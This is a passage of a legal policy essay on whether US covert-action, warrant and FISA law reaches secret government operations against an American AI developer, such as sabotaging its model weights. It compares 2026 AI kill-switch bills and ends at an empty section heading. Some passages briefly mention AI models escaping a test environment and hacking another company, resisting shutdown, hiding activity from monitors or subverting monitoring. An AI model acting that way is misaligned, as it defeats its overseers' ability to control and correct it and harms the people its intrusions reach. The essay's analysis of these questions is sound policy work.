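Export licensing is a harder case for the foreign-aim reading. Suppose the Commerce Department sends Corvane a private letter forbidding it to serve a foreign army, and never acknowledges the letter. The purpose is to affect military conditions abroad, much as in the foreign-access theory behind the June 2026 export order, and none of the exclusions plainly covers trade licensing. A defender of the reading could cite the 1991 conferees' joint explanatory statement, which said the definition should not include activities that nobody had previously understood to be covert actions. That may be enough to exclude routine licensing. But opponents can cite the same passage to argue that the definition doesn't cover sabotage of an American company, unless the defender can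 show that officials before 1991 would have called it a covert action.

### Who decides what counts

Only the president can authorize a covert action. According to the CIA's 2017 regulation on covert action, Executive Order 12333 requires the National Security Council to send the president a recommendation, including any dissents, before the president decides. The council must also review continuing operations for effectiveness and legality. The CIA redacted the details of its internal review from the public copy of the regulation.

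This process begins only after someone recognizes a proposal as a covert action, and agency lawyers usually make that first judgment. At the CIA, the general counsel's office interprets the procedures for work inside the United States and consults senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on significant questions. Commerce Department lawyers have less reason to be familiar with findings and might handle the secret order case as an export matter without considering § 3093.

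Officials can have reasons to prefer one label over another because, as DeVine explains, the label affects which committees hear about an operation and when. The armed services committees, for example, often learn of a secret military operation only after it has started. Officials can also make mistakes. Gorski cites a 2002 report in which the CIA's inspector general found that few managers could accurately state the rules for keeping and sharing information about Americans.

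Congress can challenge how the executive branch classifies an operation once it knows about the operation. In 1991 the Senate committee said that, in its view, none of the counterintelligence activities the Defense Department had reported to it were covert actions, but it could not judge activities the department had not reported. The committee also complained that years of case-by-case decisions had left both branches unsure of the definition's limits.

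Courts normally have no part in deciding whether an operation is a covert action. Section 3093 sets out duties the president and the agencies owe to Congress. It doesn't require a judge to approve that decision or expressly allow the target to sue over a missing finding. In the secret entry case, Corvane doesn't know that anyone has broken in. If it found out, it would probably sue over the break-in itself, which a judge could rule on without deciding whether the operation was a covert action. Individual members of Congress would also struggle to sue, because courts rarely let them sue over an injury to Congress as a whole.

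The company would not find it easier to sue under the executive order. Reagan's draft included a new clause stating that the order gave no rights to any person or organization. According to the officials' comparison, they added it to strengthen the government's position in litigation. A judge might still have to interpret the definition in an unusual case, such as one in which an official charged with breaking into Corvane's network relied on a finding as a defense.

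## The view that warrants and surveillance law already govern secret entry

Neither reading of § 3093 requires a finding for a purely domestic operation. One response is that none is needed, because a judge must approve a secret entry at home in advance. On this view, Congress made presidents sign findings for operations abroad because no judge supervises them. It is no stranger for FBI agents to search an office in Tulsa without a finding than for CIA officers to break into one in a foreign capital without a warrant. A judge can also refuse approval, a power that the eight members of Congress who are told about a sensitive covert action lack.

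The argument is strongest in the secret entry case, where the government intrudes on private property, and much weaker in the secret order and disguised pressure cases, which involve no entry.

### What a judge would have to approve

The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and it requires that a warrant rest on probable cause and describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The Supreme Court applies the amendment to business premises as well as homes. Copying weights from Corvane's private network is a search. Altering them is probably a seizure too, since the Court said in 1984 that officials seize property when they meaningfully interfere with the owner's possession of it. An agency can't avoid the amendment just by invoking national security. In 1972 the Court required a warrant for wiretaps of domestic groups that the government considered a security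 threat, though it didn't decide whether the government needs one to watch foreign powers and their agents, an area where presidents have claimed more power.

Secrecy does not by itself make a search unreasonable. In *Dalia v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a secret FBI entry into a New Jersey businessman's office to plant a microphone, because the agents had a judge's surveillance order. So a judge could let agents into Corvane's network without the company's knowledge.

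Agents usually get search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Only a federal law enforcement officer or a government lawyer may apply, so the National Security Agency would need the FBI or a prosecutor to apply for one. A Rule 41 warrant can cover evidence of a crime, contraband, and property that someone has used or intends to use to commit a crime. Agents could search Corvane even though it is not suspected of anything, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that police may search the premises of an innocent third party, in that case a student newspaper, if they have probable cause to think that evidence is there.

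Rule 41 used to confine most warrants to the judge's own district, which caused trouble when investigators did not know where a computer was. In one case, the FBI took over a child abuse website and used a single Virginia warrant to plant code on visitors' computers "wherever located". A district court found that the warrant broke the rule then in force, according to Midpage's *United States v. Gabriel Werdene* (2018). An amendment that took effect in December 2016 allows remote searches across district lines when a suspect has used technology to hide a computer's location or, under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), when hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. These exceptions would not matter much for a single data center outside Tulsa, because a judge in that district could approve the search under the ordinary rule.

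Officers who search a computer remotely must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a copy of the warrant. A judge may delay this notice if it would, for example, seriously endanger the investigation or lead someone to destroy evidence. The first delay normally lasts up to 30 days, though the judge can set a later date if the facts justify it. Each extension should normally last no more than 90 days and requires an updated case from the government, but the statute does not limit the number of extensions. If the FBI feared that a spy on Corvane's staff would hear about the search, it might keep the company uninformed for a year or more, but it would have to keep going back to the judge.

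### FBI operations on private computers

The FBI has changed software on privately owned American computers without asking the owners. In early 2021, hackers broke into servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left web shells, small scripts that let them return. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March. The Justice Department (2021) asked a Texas court for a warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B). Agents then used the web shells to send each server a command to delete them, and according to SecurityWeek, the servers' owners did not know.

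Later operations followed the same pattern. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes the removal of malware from home and small-office routers that Chinese state hackers had linked into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The department also spent several months deleting PlugX, a spying program that another Chinese group had put on Windows computers. In April 2026 it announced Operation Masquerade, in which the FBI repaired routers that Russian military intelligence had been using to redirect internet traffic and steal passwords. The latest operation, described in the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), removed malware that criminals had used to open the way for ransomware.

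| Operation | Machines | What the FBI changed | Legal basis | When owners were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange servers, announced April 2021 | Hundreds in the US | Copied and deleted web shells | Warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | After the removal, by FBI email or through their internet providers |
| KV Botnet, December 2023, announced January 2024 | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted malware and blocked contact with the machines controlling it | Warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | Around the announcement, directly or through providers |
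| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Deleted malware | Nine search and seizure warrants | Around the January 2025 announcement, through providers |
| Masquerade, announced April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states; no total published | Reset traffic settings and closed off the hackers' way in | Court authorization | From the announcement, through providers |
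| Gootloader, announced November 2026 | Over 100 servers; no separate US figure | Removed malware | Court authorization, with warrants unsealed that week | No date published; a nonprofit helped to notify victims |

The Justice Department also disrupted a separate Russian-controlled network of hundreds of routers in January 2024.

The government normally applies for a search warrant without the other side present, and in these operations the owners had no chance to object beforehand. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* for the KV Botnet was under seal, as was its request for the ninth PlugX warrant. The Record reported that a court first approved the PlugX operation in August 2024, but the public did not learn of it until the following January. Owners of infected computers typically had not noticed PlugX either, so two governments had accessed their computers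 without their knowledge.

The FBI's malware-removal operations are good evidence for the view that a judge must approve secret entry. Few people would sue the FBI for deleting a Chinese spy's malware, yet the Justice Department went to court, nine times for PlugX alone. Its lawyers evidently thought they needed a warrant, or at least that acting without one was too risky. But the public knows about these operations because the government announced them, and an agency that entered a network without a warrant would probably not announce it.

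### From malware to model weights

In most of these cases, the FBI removed something that an intruder had put on the machine, so the owner had little reason to object. In the KV Botnet and Masquerade operations, the FBI went further and changed the routers' own settings to close off the intruder's way in. Under the National Security Agency's plan for Corvane, the agency would damage Corvane's own valuable property so that it is not worth stealing.

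The FBI tested its router commands beforehand and reported that they did not affect the devices' normal functions. Owners could undo the KV Botnet changes by restarting the router and the Masquerade changes by resetting it. In the secret entry case, by contrast, the agency wants to change how the model functions, and the change works only if Corvane doesn't know there is something to undo.

Some earlier warrant papers expressly ruled out this kind of change. Newman (2021), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, sought a warrant to search computers infected with the Emotet malware. The warrant did not allow agents to copy content or alter the computers' functionality beyond the steps it listed. The Justice Department (2023) used the same language about functionality in its application concerning the Qakbot botnet. A judge asked to let the government spoil Corvane's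 model would notice that it was seeking permission to do what it had earlier promised not to do.

The government could still make a reasonable argument for copying the weights. If customers had used the model to break into hospital networks, the weights would arguably be property used in a crime, and investigators might need a copy to show what the model could do. The argument is weaker in the secret entry case, where the suspected crime is a foreign service's attempt to steal the weights. Prosecutors can usually prove an attempted theft from access logs and messages without taking the property, so a careful judge might let investigators copy the logs but not the weights.

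Altering the originals is much harder to justify. Rule 41 lets a judge authorize officers to search for and seize property, and the malware cases fit because deleting a file takes it away from the machine. Retraining or corrupting a company's lawful product neither searches for anything nor removes anything illicit. Officers sometimes break a door or a lock during a lawful search, but that damage is incidental, whereas here it is the purpose of the entry. The Supreme Court warned in 1998 that excessive or unnecessary destruction during a search can violate the Fourth Amendment even when the entry itself was lawful.

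The precedent therefore probably extends to copying weights in an unusual criminal case, but not to sabotaging them. No judge seems to have the power to approve sabotage under Rule 41, so it would be more accurate to say that the warrant rules forbid it than that they govern it. Defenders of the view can accept this and argue that if no judge may approve an operation, there is no need for a procedure for the president to approve it either.

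### FISA and the foreign agent test

The National Security Agency would probably prefer the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, to a criminal warrant. Congress passed FISA in 1978 to put spying inside the United States under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Under the basic test described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must show probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the place or facility in question.

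Corvane would normally fail the first part. It is a private American company, and neither its foreign customers nor its foreign shareholder makes it a foreign power. An American company can be an agent of a foreign power if, for instance, it knowingly spies for one in a way that may break criminal law, but being the victim of a spy service does not make a company its agent. The attorney general can approve some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but only if it solely targets channels that only foreign powers use, or technical signals from property they openly control. A data center in Oklahoma that serves American customers does not fit either category.

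The agency could target the spy instead. If it had good evidence that one of Corvane's engineers worked for the foreign service, the court could approve surveillance of the engineer's account on the company's network, since the target is using it. Corvane might never find out. The order would include procedures limiting what the agency keeps about other Americans, and it would not cover the rest of the network.

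FISA's rules on physical searches come closer to covering secret entry than Rule 41 does. They cover intrusions meant to reproduce or alter property, and they allow the court to approve a search of property that belongs to a foreign agent or is in transit to a foreign power. If the engineer had already copied the weights and was about to send them abroad, the government could argue that the court may let it tamper with the stolen copy in transit. That argument would be hard to apply to the originals in Tulsa. The government must also be seeking foreign intelligence, so an agency that only wants to weaken the model would not qualify.

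FISA's history complicates the claim that domestic law was already complete when Congress defined covert action in 1991. FISA then covered only electronic surveillance. Congress added physical searches in 1994, after agents searched the home of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, with the attorney general's approval but no warrant. The drafters of the 1991 act may have assumed that the Fourth Amendment covered secret break-ins at home, but they could not have relied on a FISA procedure for them.

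### Section 702 and data centers

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes their procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives to "electronic communication service providers", which must help with the collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

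Corvane can't be one of those targets, because section 702 covers only foreign people and organizations outside the United States. It could, however, be a provider. If a foreign army officer uses Corvane's model through an online account, the government could probably direct the company to hand over the officer's conversations. But the model's weights are not the officer's communications, and a directive to help with collection gives the government no evident power to damage what a company sells.

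In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider. The surveillance court and its appeals court had ruled that one unnamed company, which press reports described as a data center business, fell outside the old definition. The new wording adds any service provider that has access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. Supporters called the change a narrow fix, but critics objected that it could also reach a landlord or a firm that services the equipment.

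For an AI developer, the change matters most if someone else runs its data center. If Corvane rents space outside Tulsa, the government could try to send a directive to the building's operator, who would have to keep it secret, perhaps even from Corvane. The collection would still have to concern a foreign target abroad. But the operator could have access to nearly everything in the building, and Corvane could not check whether the government was staying within that limit.

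The 2024 act was due to lapse in April 2026. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reported that Congress extended it to June 12 but then failed to agree on another extension, with members of both parties voting against one. All of Title VII of FISA, including section 702, expired on June 12. Collection continued because existing certifications and directives stay in force until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court approved the last one-year certification in March, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. Until then, companies that refuse a valid directive risk a contempt ruling. They can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, but McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reported that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail.

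Congress has not settled what comes next. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to revive section 702 through the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House intelligence committee, expects a very different law if members wait until next year. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) presents a letter from that group and 26 others opposing the use of the defense bill. Most of the argument is about whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages. A company like Corvane would have more reason to watch a less prominent proposal in Senate bill S. 3893, which would narrow the definition of a provider. If Congress passes nothing, the government will generally have to go back to seeking individual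 orders and showing that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

The FBI can also get some records without a judge's approval by sending a national security letter. It can use these letters in counterintelligence or terrorism investigations to demand limited information, such as a subscriber's name and billing records, and it often forbids the recipient to mention the letter. The recipient can ask a court to review the demand and the gag. A letter might help the FBI identify the person behind a suspicious Corvane account, but the FBI could not use one to make the company hand over the weights or as authority to enter the network.

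### Entry that no court hears about

The main objection to relying on judges is that they can rule only on cases someone brings to them. The FBI can apply for a warrant before it enters Corvane's network, or Corvane can sue afterward. If the National Security Agency enters without applying and Corvane's engineers keep blaming their training run for what went wrong, nobody is in a position to enforce the Fourth Amendment, even though it still forbids the entry.

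Suspicion is usually not enough to get into court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702 because they often spoke to the kind of foreigners it targets. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown the required injury. They could not prove that the government was intercepting their calls, and the Court would not count the money they had spent to avoid interception. A Corvane executive who merely found the model's poor results suspicious would probably lack standing too.

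The Court responded to the concern that nobody could ever sue by noting that prosecutors must notify defendants when they use such surveillance as evidence. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been doing so when the evidence originally came from section 702 surveillance, and the Justice Department began sending those notices only in late 2013. This casts doubt on any theory that relies on the government to tell people when they have grounds to complain. Corvane may never receive such a notice, because there may never be a prosecution.

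*Clapper* would matter less if the engineers found evidence of an intrusion, such as an access log or an altered file that matches no backup. The company could then point to an injury that had already happened. It would still have to show that the intruder was the US government and not the foreign service the agency was worried about, and skilled intruders try to hide who they are. Corvane might well discover the damage, report it to the FBI as foreign sabotage, and be treated as the victim of a foreign attack.

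A company that could identify the government might next face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosure would harm national security. Courts sometimes dismiss the whole case if it can't proceed safely without the evidence. In 2021 a federal appeals court relied on the privilege to end the Wikimedia Foundation's lawsuit over the National Security Agency's interception of internet traffic, although Wikimedia had offered technical evidence that the agency was copying its communications. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a FISA procedure that lets judges examine surveillance material in private does not replace the privilege.

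Companies' own secrecy can add to the problem. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, warned a House subcommittee that government secrecy combined with companies' trade secrets can leave details of AI surveillance "inaccessible to plaintiffs". He was discussing the government's use of AI to watch people, but a secret entry into an AI company would also involve both kinds of secrecy. Even the surveillance court's rulings can be hard to get. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the administration was almost two weeks past a legal deadline to declassify one.

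Suing individual officials for money has become difficult too. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home without a warrant. The Court has not extended that ruling to a new kind of case since 1980. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it told judges to leave the question of damages to Congress if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to decide it, and it treated national security as such a reason. A claim that intelligence officers had sabotaged an AI model would almost certainly count as a new kind of case.

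Corvane could try to sue the United States itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which covers ordinary wrongs such as trespass. The government would answer that the act exempts officials' discretionary policy choices. Corvane could reply that officials have no discretion to violate the Constitution. Appeals courts are split on that argument. Corvane could also ask a court to order the agency to stop, or to return copies of its files under Rule 41. The evidence rules that protect criminal defendants would not help, because nobody is prosecuting Corvane. Those rules did not help Werdene either, because the appeals court found that the agents had relied on the flawed warrant in good faith and let prosecutors keep the evidence.

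The last obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It makes it a crime to break into Corvane's network and damage its files, but it exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. An agency lawyer could argue that keeping a dangerous model away from a foreign spy is a protective activity and therefore exempt.

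The word "lawfully" is a good answer to that argument. The exemption protects agents who already have legal authority, such as a warrant, but does not create that authority. If it did, any agency could make a break-in lawful by approving it, and the FBI would not have needed nine warrants to delete PlugX. FISA also makes it a crime for officials to search property for foreign intelligence without statutory authority. But the Justice Department would have to bring the charges, and it may have approved the operation.

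Defenders of the warrant view reply more broadly that every legal rule depends on someone discovering violations. An official willing to break into Corvane without a warrant might be just as willing to do it without a finding, so they argue that a finding requirement would only add another rule to break. Judges also deter officials who do not expect to lose a lawsuit, because employees talk, logs survive and a later administration may prosecute.

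The reply is fair for officials who deliberately break the law. It works less well for those who have persuaded themselves that they are acting legally, which is the more likely problem when the exemption for protective activity is open to argument and the lawyers work in secret. A judge can correct their reasoning only if they decide they need a warrant. A finding requirement would also expose their reasoning to the president and some members of Congress.

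## Is the missing domestic regime a ban to keep or a gap to fill?

Requiring a finding for secret operations at home might expose some bad legal reasoning, but it would also imply that a president may approve such operations. People who see the missing procedure as a ban regard that implication as the main danger. They argue that Congress made no rules for domestic covert action because the government should not engage in it, and that new rules would license a forbidden practice. People who see a gap expect the government to act secretly in an AI emergency regardless of the law, and they want at least a few members of Congress to know about it.

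### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a large program of covert action inside the United States called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". It first targeted the Communist Party and later the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, Black political groups and the student left. Agents mailed anonymous letters to break up marriages, fed damaging stories to friendly reporters and tried to get people fired from their jobs. In 1969 headquarters approved an anonymous letter telling the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Black Panthers planned to kill him, in the hope that he would retaliate.

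The public learned of COINTELPRO because antiwar activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. One page included the program's name without explaining it. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the program the next month, but Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, had to sue to obtain documents that explained it.

A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated COINTELPRO in 1975 and 1976. Its staff report, *COINTELPRO: The FBI's Covert Action Programs Against American Citizens*, described the program as a "sophisticated vigilante operation" to stop people from exercising their First Amendment rights, and called "counterintelligence" the wrong word for it. The FBI had taken its methods from its work against foreign spies. William Sullivan, who had run its domestic intelligence division, testified that the bureau used these methods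 at home without distinguishing between kinds of targets.

The report's title shows that Senate staff called purely domestic operations covert action 15 years before Congress defined the term in the 1991 statute. But the staff were describing an abuse, while the statute's drafters wanted to preserve an accepted foreign practice, so the title is weak evidence that § 3093 covers domestic operations. It better supports the view that Congress knew what domestic covert action looked like and did not want any.

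COINTELPRO gives some support to the fear of licensing, because it had an approval procedure that did not make it lawful. Field offices sent proposals to headquarters, which approved 2,370 of 3,247. The Church Committee found that the FBI had also described parts of the program to some attorneys general and to a House appropriations subcommittee. This limited notice did not stop the program. Supporters of a finding requirement can fairly answer that the briefings were partial and that no president had to sign anything.

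### Which limits a president can change

The Church Committee wanted Congress to write limits on the FBI's domestic security work into law. Congress debated a charter for the bureau in 1979 and 1980 but never passed one. The main limits come from guidelines that Attorney General Edward Levi issued in 1976, which tied domestic security investigations to groups likely to break federal law through force or violence. An early draft would have let the attorney general approve nonviolent "preventive action" when violence was imminent, but Levi left that provision out of the final version. The provision is probably the closest the government has come to openly licensing domestic disruption, and Levi's decision to drop it is good evidence for the ban view. But later attorneys general loosened the guidelines in 1983, 2002 and 2008 without a vote in Congress, and the next one could loosen them again.

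The CIA's limits are firmer. Since 1947 the National Security Act has denied the agency "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions", and only Congress can change that. The act doesn't define internal security functions, and it did not stop the CIA from spying on antiwar activists, but a campaign to weaken an American company because its product is dangerous at home looks like one. In the disguised pressure case, the CIA would face the 1947 act's limits if it called its aim domestic, and if it called its aim foreign, the campaign would be a covert action that needs a finding, at least on the foreign-aim reading. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department face no equivalent bar.

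Executive Order 12333 covers all the intelligence agencies. With narrow exceptions, it allows only the FBI to search property in the United States without the owner's consent, which should rule out the National Security Agency's plan to enter Corvane's network on its own. The order also bars the other agencies from collecting foreign intelligence at home to learn about Americans' domestic activities. But a president can rewrite the order without Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2008.

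A president may not even need to rewrite the executive order before departing from it. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse told the Senate about a Justice Department legal opinion he had read. According to the opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, not violated it. The public could therefore be reading a rule that no longer applies. The order's ban on covert action meant to sway American politics is safer, because Congress also put it in statute, in § 3093(f).

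Criminal law applies to officials in every agency, and prosecutors have occasionally used it against them. In 1980 a jury convicted two former FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, of conspiring to violate citizens' rights. They had approved warrantless break-ins at the homes of people connected to the Weather Underground, a violent left-wing group. Presidents cannot repeal criminal statutes, but they can pardon people who break them, and President Reagan pardoned both men in 1981.

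These rules do not amount to a general ban. No statute forbids secret domestic action as such, and the executive branch itself wrote many of the detailed limits on the FBI and the National Security Agency. People who want to preserve a ban have a good argument that secret domestic action is illegitimate, but a weaker one that Congress has outlawed it.

### Pressure through third parties

For disguised pressure, the most useful recent precedent is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. According to the NRA's complaint, after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives from Lloyd's, the insurance market, and told them her agency would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also issued public letters urging insurers and banks to consider the risks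 of dealing with the NRA.

The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize a speaker freely, but they may not coerce its business partners in order to punish or suppress its views.

If the CIA pressured Corvane's bank because the chief executive had attacked the administration's AI policy, the case would closely resemble *Vullo*. In the case described here, though, the agency is worried about what the model can do to computer networks. Those capabilities are not obviously a viewpoint, and courts have not settled whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. Corvane would have to show that the government was targeting its opinions, not just its product.

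The company would also have to show coercion. Judges look at the official's words and tone, any regulatory power over the third party, whether the third party took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The CIA has no regulatory power over a utility in Oklahoma. Paying a chip distributor to run out of stock involves no threat, and a bank that does not know it is dealing with the government can hardly feel threatened by it. The better the agency hides its role, the less the case resembles *Vullo*. A banking regulator who made the same request openly would face much more legal risk.

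The NRA could sue because Vullo had acted partly in public, whereas Corvane would know only that a loan had fallen through. Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that plaintiffs who accused federal officials of pushing social media companies to suppress their posts lacked standing, because they had not tied the suppression closely enough to the officials. Corvane would have similar trouble connecting a delayed power line to the CIA.

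The NRA won in the Supreme Court but has not received damages from Vullo, because an appeals court gave her qualified immunity in 2025. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. *Vullo* supports the claim that some disguised pressure is already forbidden, but it provides no way to discover that pressure.

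### The argument for reporting what will happen anyway

People who want to fill the gap can point to how the government behaved in 2026. In June, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models. Developers who take part let the government examine a new model up to 30 days before its release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the framework secret. De Mooy writes that the process ran informally in its first two months, relying on government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that refusing would be worse for them than complying.

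That order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government resorts to emergency export controls and "closed-door pressure" because it has no standard process. The companies knew who was pressing them, so neither episode was a covert operation, but both suggest that an administration short of time and clear authority will improvise.

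An emergency might also give officials a real reason for secrecy. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A warning sent over Corvane's network might reach the company's model if it had subverted the monitoring, or a foreign spy if one worked on the security team. If the law recognized only public orders, officials would have to either risk alerting the model or the spy, or ignore the law.

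The history of foreign covert action supports this side up to a point. The CIA had run such operations for more than two decades before Hughes-Ryan, which required a record of them and reports to Congress. In 1985 John McMahon could refuse further help with the Iran shipments because the president had not signed a finding. A National Security Agency officer with doubts about the secret entry case could similarly ask to see a warrant, but a CIA officer with doubts about the disguised pressure case has no equivalent document to ask for.

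The same episode shows why the other side worries that a signature can make a doubtful plan look respectable to the people who have to carry it out. McMahon's objection led only to a retroactive finding.

The seriousness of the licensing problem depends on what a domestic finding would do. Congress could bar domestic findings from authorizing anything illegal, as it did with findings under § 3093. It could also create a duty to report without any power to approve. An agency that secretly acted against an American company would then have to tell the intelligence committees, and the law would state that reporting the act did not make it legal.

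That design would answer most of the objection, but officials might still assume that reporting an operation made it acceptable, especially if the committees heard about it and did nothing. For sabotage and disguised pressure, the risk seems worth taking only if Congress also puts the prohibition in statute. Otherwise the reporting duty would be the only provision on such operations, and lawyers could read it as tacit permission.

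### What lawmakers and analysts proposed in 2026

The main proposals of 2026 mostly concern formal orders, audits and incident reports. They do not call for covert action, and a company subject to one of the orders would know who had issued it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in July by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a model resisting a shutdown, hiding what it is doing from its monitors, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct nobody intended. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

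The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues the same day, would give the commerce secretary the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The bill grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. The draft relies on published safety plans, outside audits and confidential incident reports, and has no emergency shutdown power.

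Rasser wants an independent agency whose remedies grow stronger with the risk. A narrow flaw in a model's safeguards might call for a patch and monitoring, and a moderate increase in the risk of misuse might call for conditions on release. If users could bypass the safeguards on a dangerous capability, the agency could restrict access temporarily. For an acute threat, it would issue an emergency order after a 72-hour review and a full written decision within 30 days.

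| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Great American AI Act | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | H.R. 9917, introduced July 23, 2026 | H.R. 9925, introduced July 23, 2026 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Essay, July 2026 |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce secretary | Nobody can order a shutdown; a Commerce Department center oversees the audits | The agency's leaders, on fixed terms |
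| What may stay secret | Nonpublic information from the company | Provisional orders, redacted parts of final orders, classified annexes | Incident reports, redacted parts of company reports | Classified assessments, but not the basic findings |
| Who is notified | Users where practicable; Congress, with no deadline | Four congressional committees within 3 days | The center, and state attorneys general who opt in | The public, through unclassified findings |
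| Review | The secretary, then a federal appeals court | A department hearing, then a federal district court | A court, if an attorney general sues the company | Courts, plus audits by Congress's watchdog |
| Covert operations | Not covered | Not authorized, and some forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In September, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his own bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026), but Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026).

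Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse.

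Disagreement about state law has complicated the House proposals too. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced models, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower override, limited to state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

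### How secret an order could be

The AI Kill Switch Act would make the secret order case very hard to carry out. Corvane would have to tell its users, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, so the chief executive could not withdraw the model without saying why. The secretary also could not issue the order on the facts of that case, because the bill requires an incident that has already occurred and Corvane's model has only shown that it could break into networks.

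The bill's review requirements are weaker. Corvane would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. Corvane could then go to the appeals court in Washington if it filed within 60 days of the order.

The FRONTIER Act leaves more room for secrecy. The commerce secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional orders, which need only a preliminary determination and can last 45 days. In an urgent case, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning the company. Corvane could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. But until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. If Corvane said nothing, a provisional order could run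 its full 45 days without the public learning of it.

A final order would require a written finding, but a different kind from the one § 3093 requires. A cabinet secretary would make it, it would concern a danger instead of a foreign policy objective, and the company would receive a copy. The order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding on current facts.

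De Mooy would let officials classify technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. The government could then conceal how Corvane's model breaks into networks, but it would have to admit that it had restricted the model. Rasser would also have an order lapse if the agency misses its deadlines. Both ideas would make formal orders less secret, but they would do nothing about an operation whose existence officials deny.

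### A clause that would forbid some secret operations

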